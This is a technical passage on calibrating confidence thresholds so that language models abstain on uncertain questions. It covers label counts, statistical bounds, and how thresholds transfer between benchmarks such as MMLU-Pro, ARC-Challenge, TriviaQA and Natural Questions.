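The averages fit this explanation only in part. AskUbuntu has 3.6 relevant documents per query and CMedQAv1 has 1.8, yet their weights worked equally well on other datasets. StackOverflow's count is close to that of three other datasets, but its weights did poorly overall. A mismatch in the number of relevant documents is therefore a useful warning sign, but a match does not guarantee a good transfer. Labelling a small number of target queries solves the problem. A newly fitted score outperformed the spread with between 9 and 80 labelled queries, depending on the dataset.

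A score for mathematical reasoning transferred more easily. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a language model's internal state, as it writes, the chance that its final answer will be right. The system stops writing and abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold. They trained the probe on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and used it on the competition problems of OlympiadBench, where it did almost as well as a probe trained there. Transfer in the other direction lost slightly more accuracy. The transferred probe beat every other method they tested in both directions. However, they compared accuracy at equal abstention rates, so they tested how well the probe ranked answers and did not test whether a promised error rate would have held.

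### Misses from sampling alone

A threshold misses its target slightly even when it is used on the dataset it was set on. Davidov and colleagues measured this for the abstention rate, the share of questions the system refuses. To refuse 30% of questions, they set the threshold so that 30% of a held-out sample scored below it. On new questions, the achieved rate differed from the intended rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average, for two models on both mathematics datasets.

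Sampling theory predicts misses of about this size. Suppose a threshold is meant to refuse a fraction a of questions, and the calibration and test samples contain n and m questions. The gap between the intended and achieved refusal rates then has a standard deviation of about √(a(1 − a)(1/n + 1/m)), and the average miss is about 0.8 times that.

In the reranker study, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues set thresholds on 80% of StackOverflow's 2,980 queries and tested them on the rest. The formula predicts an average miss of 1.1 points when the intended abstention rate is 10% or 90%, and 1.8 points when it is 50%. The average misses they measured with the fitted score were the same, so sampling explains all of the error. With samples of this size, a miss of one or two points after a change of domain would not be evidence of a problem.

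An abstention rate is also much easier to guarantee than an error rate, because it depends only on the scores. A developer can set it using unlabelled questions from the target domain. But it guarantees little about the accuracy of the remaining answers. When Davidov and colleagues' system refused 90% of the questions, Microsoft's small model Phi-3 got 1% of its remaining answers wrong on GSM8K and 36% on OlympiadBench.

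### What the successful moves had in common

In the two tests with an error target, the researchers changed only the material and kept the same model, prompts, scoring method and task. The models still had to state facts that Wikipedia could confirm, or choose the answer a person would prefer. The error rate at each score therefore has a good chance of staying the same, so the main risk is a change in the mix of scores. The reranker weights failed when the link between scores and quality changed, since the same pattern of scores meant a good ranking on one dataset and a poor one on another.

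Jung and colleagues also had a safety margin, because the true risk of a certified threshold normally starts somewhat below the target and can rise a little without the user noticing. Goren and colleagues had no such margin, so their average risk had to stay close to the target by itself.

These successes come from very few moves between domains. Goren and colleagues tested one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and Jung and colleagues split a single collection by chatbot. Both tests are robustness checks in papers that propose a new method, and researchers may be less likely to publish such a check when it fails. The reranker study covers 30 moves between datasets, but it used only one reranker and did not carry a threshold from one dataset to another.

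## From MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge: how many target labels are needed

Unlike a new prompt, a new domain needs a new answer key, so the cost of recalibrating depends on how many labels are enough. Salem and colleagues studied this by moving thresholds from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge. MMLU-Pro is a harder variant of the MMLU benchmark with ten answer options per question, while ARC questions have four. The risk target was again 10% and δ was 5%. They compared four ways to set the threshold:

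- Source only: calibrate on labelled MMLU-Pro questions and keep the threshold.
- Reweighted source: use the same labels, but give more weight to questions that look like ARC questions.
- Target only: ignore MMLU-Pro and calibrate on up to 500 labelled ARC questions.
- Pooled: put the labels from both benchmarks into one calibration set.

The table shows the share of ARC questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The first two methods use no ARC labels, so their figures vary only by chance.

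| ARC labels | Source only | Reweighted source | Target only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8% | 37.8% | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 28.8% | 37.8% | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 28.7% | 37.7% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 37.7% | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 100 ARC labels, Llama answered almost twice as many questions as with the MMLU-Pro threshold. Gains were small beyond 250 labels. In the experiments without a shift, Llama's selective risk on ARC was 6.7% at an answer rate of 70% and 13.6% at 90%. With the most permissive threshold that truly meets the 10% target, Llama would therefore probably answer about 80% of the questions, and 250 labels are enough to achieve most of the possible increase in answer rate.

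### Why the MMLU-Pro threshold was too strict

A threshold from a harder benchmark is usually safe on an easier one. Calibrating Llama on MMLU-Pro gives a much higher threshold than ARC needs, because too many of its MMLU-Pro answers are wrong at the lower one. At the higher threshold, Llama answered only about 9% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Its confidence is high more often on ARC, where it answered 29%, but a threshold calibrated on ARC would have let it answer 70%, so the transferred threshold unnecessarily withheld about 40 answers per 100 questions.

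Salem and colleagues report only answer rates for this comparison, so the low risk is an inference. It is fairly safe because the selective risk was 2.0% when their hierarchical method cut Llama's answer rate on ARC to 48%, and the moved threshold is even stricter.

With only source labels, Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions. Salem and colleagues attribute this to an MMLU-Pro threshold that was too conservative for ARC, but their appendix suggests a simpler reason: neither model had a threshold to transfer. Both got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no candidate threshold passed the test, so the system abstained on everything by default. A model with a high base error rate may still be reliable when it is most confident, which would allow a strict threshold, but these two evidently were not. Yet after calibration on ARC, Qwen could answer 85% of the ARC questions, more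 than Llama. Failure to certify a threshold on a hard source is therefore not evidence that the model will fail on the target.

The result was even worse when Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, to the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The system answered nothing under any of the four methods. They conclude that thresholds do not transfer between open-ended datasets of this kind, but the target-only method, which uses no source data, also failed with 500 TriviaQA labels. The difficulty therefore lies in TriviaQA itself or in the confidence score. In Kotte's experiments, a score of the same type, based on the probability of the answer's words, ranked a right TriviaQA answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for agreement among repeated answers. A better score may help more here than additional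 labels.

### Why pooling can hurt

With 25 or 50 ARC labels, pooling outperformed target-only calibration that used the same number of ARC labels, but from 100 labels onwards it fell far behind. Salem and colleagues write that pooling does not outperform target-only calibration, which contradicts their results at 25 and 50 labels.

The pooled test checks whether the error rate in the combined set is below 10%, and the source labels can dominate that rate. Suppose that at some threshold the calibration set contains 600 MMLU-Pro answers, 120 of them wrong, and 350 ARC answers, 25 of them wrong. On the ARC answers alone, the error rate is 7.1% and the threshold passes at a δ of 5%. In the pooled set, the error rate is 15.3%, so the threshold fails. Adding ARC labels lowers the pooled rate only slowly. Elsewhere in the paper, a calibration set for MMLU-Pro holds about 2,400 questions. If the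 transfer experiment used that many MMLU-Pro questions, 500 ARC labels made up only about a sixth of the pool.

With an easier source, pooling becomes unsafe instead of wasteful. Suppose 18 of the 600 source answers and 53 of the 350 target answers are wrong. The pooled error rate is 7.5%, so the threshold passes, although the system gets 15% of its target answers wrong. The certificate applies to a mix of source and target questions that will never occur in use.

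### The smallest number that can work

The minimum for target-only calibration follows from the Clopper–Pearson test. If a threshold's true selective risk were exactly α, then n independent answers would all be right with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The threshold can pass only if this probability is at most δ, which requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 10% and δ = 5%, this gives 28.4, so the test needs at least 29 answers, all correct. At this δ, 3/α is a good approximation. If some answers are wrong, the minimum rises. The table gives the number of answered examples needed at δ = 5%.

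| Wrong answers | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These totals count only answers at or above the threshold, so the number of random questions to label is the total divided by the answer rate. If the model answers 70% of the questions, the check needs 29 / 0.7, or about 42 labels, if the model makes no errors and 109 if it makes three. At the threshold moved from MMLU-Pro, the model answers 29% of the ARC questions, so checking that threshold takes about 100 labels even if every answer is right.

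A developer can avoid some of this labelling by first running the model on unlabelled questions, then labelling a random sample of those that clear the threshold. Checking the moved threshold then takes 29 labels instead of 100. To compare several candidate thresholds, the developer has to sample from all questions that clear the lowest one.

Salem and colleagues conclude from their results that a new domain requires at least 50 labelled examples, but 50 was simply the next size they tried after 25. Certification requires at least 29 labels, so it is impossible with 25 even if the model makes no mistakes. With 29, it is possible only if the model answers every question correctly.

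Fifty labels are also far too few to be safe. With 50 labels, a certified threshold must let through at least 29 of them, or 58%, so Llama should have answered roughly 58% of the test questions or more whenever certification succeeded. It answered 27.7% on average, so in at least about half of the trials the system must have found no threshold and answered nothing. A single developer with 50 labels would realistically get a system that answers either most questions or none.

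### How many labels make success likely

The minimum is enough only when the model makes almost no errors. When a threshold's true selective risk is close to the target, the test requires many answers to distinguish the two. For example, suppose the true risk is 7% and the target is 10%. With 550 answers, the model makes 38 or 39 errors on average and the test allows 43, so the threshold passes about 80% of the time.

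The next table gives approximate numbers for other true risks, with a target of 10%, a δ of 5% and a single threshold chosen in advance.

| True selective risk | Answered examples for an 80% chance of passing | Labels to collect at a 70% answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 90 |
| 5% | 180 | 260 |
| 7% | 550 | 790 |
| 8% | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| 9% | 5,400 | 7,700 |

The number of target labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the target risk, which is why Llama's answer rate levelled off. A few hundred labels are enough to certify a threshold with a risk well below 10%, but gaining the last ten percentage points or so of the answer rate requires thresholds whose risk is close to the target.

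Mistakes in the labels increase the number needed. Salem and colleagues flipped a random share of the ARC calibration labels, so that some right answers counted as wrong and some wrong answers as right. With 5% of the labels flipped, Qwen's answer rate fell from 85% to 57%, and with 10% it fell to 9%. If the true risk is r and the share of flipped labels is η, the risk appears to be r + η(1 − 2r). When η is 5%, a threshold with a true risk of 2% appears to have a risk of 6.8%, and an 80% chance of certifying it requires about 490 answers instead of 60. When labels are expensive, it may be better to check the existing ones twice than to collect more.

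Salem and colleagues found that these label flips made the system more cautious and never less safe. Random labelling mistakes have this effect when most answers are right, because they mark more right answers as wrong than wrong answers as right. A labeller who tends to accept plausible but wrong answers hides errors, which can make the threshold too permissive.

### Why the baseline exceeded its target

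All these numbers assume that the certified threshold's guarantee holds, but Salem and colleagues' violation rate on ARC was about twice the δ of 5% even without a shift. The way they tested the thresholds can explain most of the excess, though their uncorrected search through 100 thresholds may also have contributed.

Risk measured on half of the ARC questions is noisy. One comparison method set a threshold without labels, and Qwen answered about 90% of the questions with an average risk of 8.7%, but the measured risk still exceeded 10% in 14% of trials.

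Splitting one pool of questions into calibration and test halves raises the measured violation rate of a calibrated threshold. Suppose that at some threshold Qwen answers 1,054 of the questions and gets 94 wrong, a risk of 8.9% (these figures are close to its actual results). Each half contains about 527 answers, and the threshold passes if the calibration half has at most 41 errors, which happens in about 12% of random splits. The test half then has at least 53 errors, which puts its measured risk above the 10% target. The threshold therefore counts as a violation every time it passes, even though it meets the target on the whole pool. With an independent test set of the same size, it would pass and then exceed the target in only about 4% of trials.

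The search probably added few violations for Qwen. Only a threshold with a true risk above 10% can cause a real violation, and for Qwen only about seven of the 100 candidates have one. These are the thresholds that answer more than about 93% of the questions, and they share nearly all their answers, so if one fails the test, its neighbours will usually fail too. For Gemma, the risk passes 10% at a lower answer rate, so more candidates are above the limit and the search has more chances to pick one of them.

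Salem and colleagues also halved δ, which cut Qwen's violations from 11.0% to 5.4%. A stricter test reduces violations from either cause, so this result does not distinguish between them. Repeating the experiment with a scan that stops at the first failure, and with separate test questions, would show which cause is responsible.

Searching is far more likely to select a bad candidate when the tests are independent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a case in which every candidate except the safest has the same excessive risk and the errors at different candidates are independent. If each bad candidate has a chance q of passing, at least one of m passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At q = 5% and m = 100, that is over 99%. Separate groups of questions come closer to this case than nested thresholds because the groups share no answers.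 On MMLU-Pro, which has many subjects, Salem and colleagues saw violations rise from 0.6% to 14% when they stopped dividing δ among the groups, although the system answered less than 2% of the questions in either case.

Correcting for 100 thresholds by dividing δ equally among them raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 29 to 73. The scan that stops at the first failure keeps the minimum at 29, so it is the better choice when labels are few, even though it can stop early.

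### Bounds based on betting

A different statistical test might certify the same threshold with fewer labels. Kotte uses one based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each label, stakes some of it on the claim that the risk is below α. Each answer multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ(α − r),

where κ is the size of the bet and r is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the true risk is α or higher, the wealth cannot grow on average, whatever the betting strategy. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. At a δ of 5%, a wealth of 20 therefore certifies the threshold.

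Kotte caps κ at 0.5 and places no bet on the first answer. With a risk target of 10%, each right answer multiplies the wealth by at most 1.05, and a wrong answer at the full bet multiplies it by 0.55. Certification takes at least 63 answers even if none are wrong, and each error at the full bet cancels the gains from about 12 right answers. The following table compares this bound with others for a single threshold, using Kotte's formulas for the last three.

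| Bound | Error-free answers needed (α = 10%, δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 29 |
| Betting, with bets up to 0.5 | 63 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 88 |
| Hoeffding | 185 |

Betting needs fewer labels than the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, the two Kotte tested it against. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and risk target, with δ at 10%, Hoeffding certified 51, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. When Kotte used only a tenth of the data for calibration, the shares certified were 1.1%, 1.9% and 4.2%. If answers are either right or wrong, Clopper–Pearson can also be used, and it needs fewer than half as many error-free answers as betting.

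This gap exists because the bets are capped. A gambler who always bets the largest possible amount, κ = 1/(1 − α), also needs only 29 right answers, because each one multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − α). But a single wrong answer reduces the wealth to zero. Smaller bets leave some wealth after an error, but they require more right answers to reach the same wealth.

Betting is more useful than Clopper–Pearson in two other situations. It can handle partial errors, such as when a model extracts eight of ten form fields correctly, while Clopper–Pearson cannot. It also lets a developer check the wealth after each new label and stop as soon as it reaches 20, whereas checking a Clopper–Pearson bound repeatedly would invalidate it. If the true risk is 5% and the gambler always bets 0.5, certification takes about 180 answers on average, but it can take far fewer if few errors occur early on.

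Kotte's own procedure does not use this second advantage. It runs through the complete calibration set in 22 orders and keeps the lowest final wealth, so the result does not depend on one lucky order.

### Controlling the average risk

A larger saving comes from a weaker promise. Instead of certifying a threshold, a developer could ask for a risk of at most α on average over calibration samples, accepting that many samples may give a worse threshold. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, propose a rule of this kind. It picks the most permissive threshold at which

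errors + 1 ≤ α × answers.

For a target error rate of 10%, the new rule needs ten labelled answers if all are right, 20 if one is wrong and 30 if two are wrong. Clopper–Pearson needs 29, 46 and 61 in the same cases. With 500 answers, the new rule allows 49 errors and Clopper–Pearson allows 38.

Wang and colleagues compared the new rule with Clopper–Pearson on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using about 4,000 for calibration in each of 500 random splits. With a 5% target, Qwen2.5-14B kept 72% of its right answers under the new rule and 62% under Clopper–Pearson. With a 10% target, Qwen2.5-3B kept 60% and 52%. With fewer calibration labels, this difference should be larger, but the true risk should also vary more from one calibration sample to the next.

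The rule does not protect against an unlucky sample. On a set of common-sense questions with a 5% target, the average risk for one model was 4.97%, which suggests that roughly half of the thresholds had a risk above the target. The excesses and shortfalls may cancel out for a company that calibrates hundreds of similar systems, but a hospital that calibrates only one could be left with a threshold that exceeds the target risk.

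The theorem behind the rule, that an answer the system gives is wrong with probability at most α, is also wrong as stated. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions wrong and its confidence score carries no information. The selective risk is then 20% at every threshold, so with α = 10% the rule should reject them all. But if the ten highest-scoring calibration answers are all right, which has a probability of 11%, at least one threshold passes. Longer runs with a few errors can also pass, so a threshold passes in about 16% of large calibration samples. In those cases, each answer the system gives still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

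Standard conformal risk control fails here because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases. The proof still borrows a symmetry argument from it. In this example, a threshold could also be certified by chance, but this would happen in at most 5% of calibration samples.

Angelopoulos repairs the argument by giving each question a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention. The selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most α. Choosing the most permissive passing threshold then keeps the average loss below α plus a stability term, which measures how much the loss changes when one example enters or leaves the calibration set. This term is small if the score ranks answers well, because the error rate then crosses the target once and one example hardly moves the threshold. If the score ranks answers poorly, the error rate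 can stay close to the target across many thresholds, and one example may move the threshold a long way.

The repaired method lowers the target by an estimate of the stability term. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was very slightly below the required 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. *Learn then Test* was clearly more conservative. The stability term is estimated by resampling the calibration set, but Angelopoulos offers no proof that this estimate is reliable.

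Aldirawi and colleagues give a limit that needs no such estimate. With 100 candidate thresholds, the average loss exceeds the target by at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. Doubling the number of candidates barely changes this, because the limit grows with √(log m / n) for m candidates and n examples. The ImageNet estimate was much smaller than the limit, as one would expect with a good score. In both methods the excess is an average over all questions, so at an answer rate of 50%, an excess of 0.6 points in the loss means 1.2 points in the selective risk.

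Part of the difficulty is that selective risk is a ratio of errors to answers, and both counts vary with the calibration sample. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that standard conformal risk control avoids this problem by bounding the average loss over all questions. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) consider the error rate among answered questions hard to control with a finite sample without assuming a model of the data. They offer two other targets with exact guarantees.

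Their first target is the expected number of errors per question asked. A system that answers half of the questions and gets 20% of those wrong meets a 10% target. This target suits a user who can tolerate a fixed number of mistakes, such as failed follow-up tests in a laboratory.

The second target is the average error rate among the answers in a batch of new questions, counting a batch with no answers as zero. This is closer to selective risk but still weaker. A system that abstains on every question in half of the batches meets a 10% target even if it gets 20% of its answers wrong in the other half.

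## When the new task is too hard for any threshold

Collecting labels from the new domain helps only if some threshold meets the risk target there. On a hard task, there may be no such threshold, or only one that makes the system abstain on almost every input. Kotte moved thresholds to harder data in 16 runs with a risk target of 10%, and the selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. In the other two, the system answered almost nothing.

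### Sixteen moves to harder data

Twelve of the runs were on named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and other entities in a sentence. Kotte set the thresholds on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences, and used them on WNUT-17, from social media, and Few-NERD, from Wikipedia. The other four runs moved thresholds from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B.

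In question answering, any answer that does not exactly match the answer key counts as wrong. In entity recognition, a sentence can be partly right, so its loss is 1 − F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of marked names that are right and the share of real names that the model found. If a sentence contains two names and the model marks one correctly and nothing else, the loss is 0.33. The error rates for entity recognition are averages of this loss.

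Kotte used two main kinds of confidence score. The first comes from the probabilities of the words in the output. The second, self-consistency, is the share of ten further outputs, sampled at random from the model, that match its main output. Kotte did not sample further outputs from the largest model, so it has only the first kind of score.

Each cell in the table gives the error rate when the model answers everything, followed by the selective risk with the moved threshold.

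| Model | WNUT-17 | Few-NERD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% → 52% | 63% → 68% | 84% → 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49% → almost no answers | 55% → almost no answers | no run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 46% | 47% → 34% | 81% → 52% |
| Ministral-8B | 44% → 19% | 54% → 27% | 79% → 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% → 37% | 51% → 54% | 75% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% → 67% | 43% → 100% | no run |

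On Natural Questions, the thresholds removed many errors, but the remaining risk was about four to six times the target. In four of the entity runs, the answers above the threshold were worse than the model's average output. Two of these runs used the largest model, which made the fewest errors overall but had the weakest scores. A risk of 100% in a model with a base error rate of 43% suggests that very few sentences cleared the threshold in that run.

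The 14 violations are weaker evidence about certified thresholds than the count suggests. Kotte's results by task include no certified threshold at 10% for entity recognition or question answering, even on the source data, so the moved thresholds probably never had a valid certificate. Adjusting them from feedback during use also left 14 of the 16 runs above the target.

### The minimum abstention rate

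A high base error rate limits how much any system can answer. Suppose the model would get a share μ of the target questions wrong, and the system answers a share p with a selective risk of at most α. The wrong answers it gives then amount to at most αp of all questions. The wrong answers it withholds amount to at most 1 − p, the share of questions it refuses. Every wrong answer is either given or withheld, so

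μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives the minimum abstention rate:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

No confidence score can get below this limit, however many labels are available. The ideal score that Rabanser and Papernot use as a benchmark leads to the same limit.

On Natural Questions, the error rate μ averaged 80.4% across the five smaller models. A model with that error rate gets 196 of 1,000 questions right. Even if a perfect ranking puts all 196 first, a 10% error target allows only one wrong answer for every nine right ones, or about 22. The system can therefore answer at most 218 questions and must refuse the other 78%.

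The next table applies the formula to all of Kotte's datasets, using the same five-model averages. The two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice questions, and the last task is to extract fields from a document into JSON.

| Dataset | Base error rate μ | Minimum abstention, α = 10% | Minimum abstention, α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 36% | 28% | 8% |
| WNUT-17 | 48% | 42% | 26% |
| Few-NERD | 54% | 49% | 34% |
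| TriviaQA | 44% | 38% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| MMLU humanities | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| MMLU science and technology | 52% | 46% | 31% |
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Relaxing the target helps least where μ is highest. A user who accepts three wrong answers in ten still gets no answer to at least 72% of Natural Questions. A better model helps more on some tasks than on others. Moving from the 3B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5 cut the minimum at a 10% target from 50% to 19% on TriviaQA, but only from 82% to 67% on Natural Questions. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so developers should measure μ again for their own model.

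Kotte overstates the problem in calling all 16 moves infeasible because μ was above 10% on every target. With a perfect ranking, the system could have met the 10% limit while answering between 18% and 67% of the target questions, depending on the run. The formula gives the share of questions a system must refuse, and a user may be content with a system that refuses half.

For entity recognition, the true minimum can be higher than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every refused output is completely wrong. Suppose the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so μ is 50%, and the target is 25%. The formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 33%. But even with a perfect ranking, the system has to refuse half of the outputs, because many of those it refuses are only partly wrong.

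### What a poor ranking adds

In practice, models abstain far more than the minimum. On ARC-Challenge, the base error rates in Salem and colleagues' experiments imply minimum abstention rates of 3% for Qwen, 8% for Llama and 14% for Gemma. With certified thresholds and no shift, Qwen abstained on 15% of the questions, Llama on 31% and Gemma on 71%. Some of the difference comes from the certificate's built-in caution. Most of Gemma's excess must come from how its confidence scores rank its answers, because its minimum is only about five points above Llama's.

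A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 100%. In Kotte's experiments on Natural Questions, the average probability of the answer's words had an AUROC of 59%, and self-consistency had an AUROC of about 80%. For entity recognition, the word probabilities were close to useless, at 51% to 54%, while self-consistency reached 65% to 72%.

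The usefulness of an 80% AUROC depends heavily on μ. The table below shows the highest answer rate at which a threshold can meet a 10% risk target. The calculation assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the developer knows the best threshold exactly.

| AUROC | μ = 20% | μ = 44% (as on TriviaQA) | μ = 80% (as on Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
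| 100% | 89% | 62% | 22% |
| 90% | 84% | 44% | 6% |
| 80% | 70% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 42% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

When wrong answers outnumber right ones by four to one, even a small share of them with high scores can swamp the right answers. With an AUROC of 80%, the system can answer only about one Natural Questions item in 250, so users will get far fewer answers than the minimum abstention rate of 78% suggests.

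Actual scores are not normally distributed, and whether a threshold can meet the target depends more on the error rate among the highest-scoring answers than on the AUROC. A self-consistency score based on ten extra outputs has only 11 possible values, and the highest means that all ten agree with the main answer. These unanimous answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a false fact may well repeat it every time. If more than a tenth of them are wrong, no threshold meets a 10% error target, however well the score ranks the other answers.

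Combining several scores did not solve this. Kotte trained a simple model to merge them, which raised the AUROC in 23 of 34 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.4 percentage points on average over all 34. The merged score never gave a certified threshold where every individual score had failed. Training it used half of the calibration labels, and the individual scores were also limited to the remaining half, so a larger calibration set might still show some benefit.

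### Ranking at a new hospital

A change of domain can raise the base error rate and damage the ranking at the same time. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer classifier on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. At the new hospital, the classifier's accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking of the same answers would achieve. The same happened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more severely. They conclude that abstention no longer separates easy cases from hard ones, and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

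The gap could have widened even if the AUROC stayed the same, because the same AUROC lowers the answer rate more when the model makes more errors. In the table above, an AUROC of 80% gives an answer rate 19 points below that of a perfect ranking when μ is 20%, and 44 points below when μ is 44%. Comparing the AUROC at the old and new hospitals would show whether it also fell. Either way, the answer rate falls by more than the minimum abstention rate rises.

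In Kotte's figures for language models, the AUROC of self-consistency was 82% on TriviaQA and about 80% on Natural Questions, while the base error rate rose from 44% to 80%. The AUROC also hardly changed from CoNLL-2003 (71%) to Few-NERD (72%). It fell noticeably only on the social media posts of WNUT-17, to 65%. The main problem in these moves was that the models made more mistakes, while the ranking stayed about as good as before.

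### Why no threshold worked on TriviaQA

In the opposite direction, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, Salem and colleagues' system answered no questions, even when they calibrated it only on TriviaQA labels. They call the datasets structurally incompatible because open-ended questions vary widely in difficulty and the two datasets differ in answer style, so their scores do not overlap usefully.

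A mismatch cannot explain the failure when all the labels came from TriviaQA, and 500 labels should have been enough. A threshold that let through a fifth of the questions with a true risk of 2% would have passed the test in about 95% of trials. Far more than 2% of the most confident answers must therefore have been wrong, at least according to the answer key.

Kotte's Qwen2.5 models got between 27% and 55% of TriviaQA wrong, so with a perfect ranking they could have answered at least half of the questions at a 10% target. The confidence score is therefore a more likely cause of the failure than the difficulty of the questions. Word probabilities had an AUROC of about 60% in Kotte's experiments. In the bell-curve calculation, a system with that AUROC could answer almost no questions, even with unlimited labels. With the 82% AUROC of self-consistency, it could answer about 22%. Kotte tested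 different models, so these figures are only a guide to what went wrong for Salem and colleagues.

The grading may also be the problem. If a strict answer key rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording, even a model that is always right has a measured risk of 10%, and no threshold can be certified at a 10% target. A developer can check for this by reading a few dozen of the most confident "errors". If many of them are actually correct, improving the grading would help, but adding more labels graded the same way would not.

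Salem and colleagues also found no threshold when they calibrated on the hardest third of the ARC questions and tested on the same kind. They attribute this to an error rate above 10% on hard questions, but that alone doesn't rule out a threshold. Qwen got 12.6% of all ARC questions wrong. Even if all those errors fell in the hard third, its error rate there would be 38%, and with a perfect ranking it could still answer 69% of those questions while keeping the error rate on its answers at 10%. In their main version of this test, the hard third consists of the questions with the lowest confidence, so the confidence score can do little more to rank them.

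### What 100 labels can settle

A developer can rule out some targets cheaply before trying to certify a threshold. The first step is to label a random sample of target questions and count how many the model gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true μ lies within

√(ln(2/0.1) / (2n))

of the observed error rate with at least 90% confidence, where n is the number of labels. With 100 labels the margin is 12 percentage points. It is 17 points with 50 labels and 6 with 400.

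Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions wrong. Then μ is at least 68%, and the system must refuse at least 64% of questions to meet a 10% target. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is tighter here, μ is at least 72% and the minimum abstention rate rises to 69%. Each of these lower limits holds with 95% confidence, because the other 5% of the allowed error is assigned to the upper limit.

It is best to decide in advance what share of questions, c, the system has to answer to be worth using. The target is impossible when μ exceeds 1 − c(1 − α). If the system has to answer half of the questions with a risk of at most 10%, μ can be at most 55%. With 100 labelled questions, 64 wrong answers are enough to reject the plan under Clopper–Pearson, and 68 under Hoeffding.

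A low error count does not show that a good threshold exists. If the model gets 15 of 100 questions wrong, its error rate μ could be anywhere from 3% to 27%, so the minimum abstention rate is somewhere between 0% and 19%. If μ is above 10% and the score is useless, the system would still have to refuse everything.

The same 100 labels give a rough estimate of how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. With 80 wrong answers, 20 right ones and an AUROC near 80%, the estimate is accurate to within about ten points either way at 90% confidence. That is usually enough to distinguish a score like self-consistency from one that barely beats chance.

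A developer can check more directly by labelling only some of the most confident answers. They run the model on 1,000 unlabelled target questions, take the 100 answers with the highest scores and label a random 30 of those. If seven or more are wrong, the risk among such answers is above 10% with 95% confidence. As long as errors become rarer as the score rises, every lower threshold will also have a risk above 10%. Only a stricter threshold could work, and the model would then answer less than a tenth of the questions.

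If the random sample of 100 does not rule out the target, the developer can add its labels to the calibration set. This does not weaken the certificate as long as the developer fixes the candidate thresholds and the final number of labels beforehand. Giving up early on a target can only prevent a certification, so it cannot raise the chance of certifying a bad threshold.

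## Setting the threshold with labels from other domains

A developer who has no labels from the target may still have labels from domains other than the source. For example, a company about to answer questions on insurance may already have graded answers on banking, travel and phone contracts. These proxy domains stand in for the target and give an idea of how errors change when the questions change. Researchers have used proxy labels to build better confidence scores, predict risk in a new domain and choose stricter thresholds.

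### An error predictor for reading comprehension

Kamath and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a model that finds the answer to a question in a given passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used five other question sets as unfamiliar domains. In each experiment, one of the five was the proxy, and the target was an even mix of SQuAD and another of the five. Their results are averages over all 20 combinations.

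They then trained an error predictor, a small second model that estimates whether the first model's answer is right. It used seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities the first model gave to possible answers. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from the proxy, and used its estimate as the confidence score in place of the first model's top probability.

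| Confidence score | Answer rate at 20% risk | Answer rate at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, model also trained on the proxy | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD labels only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and proxy labels | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

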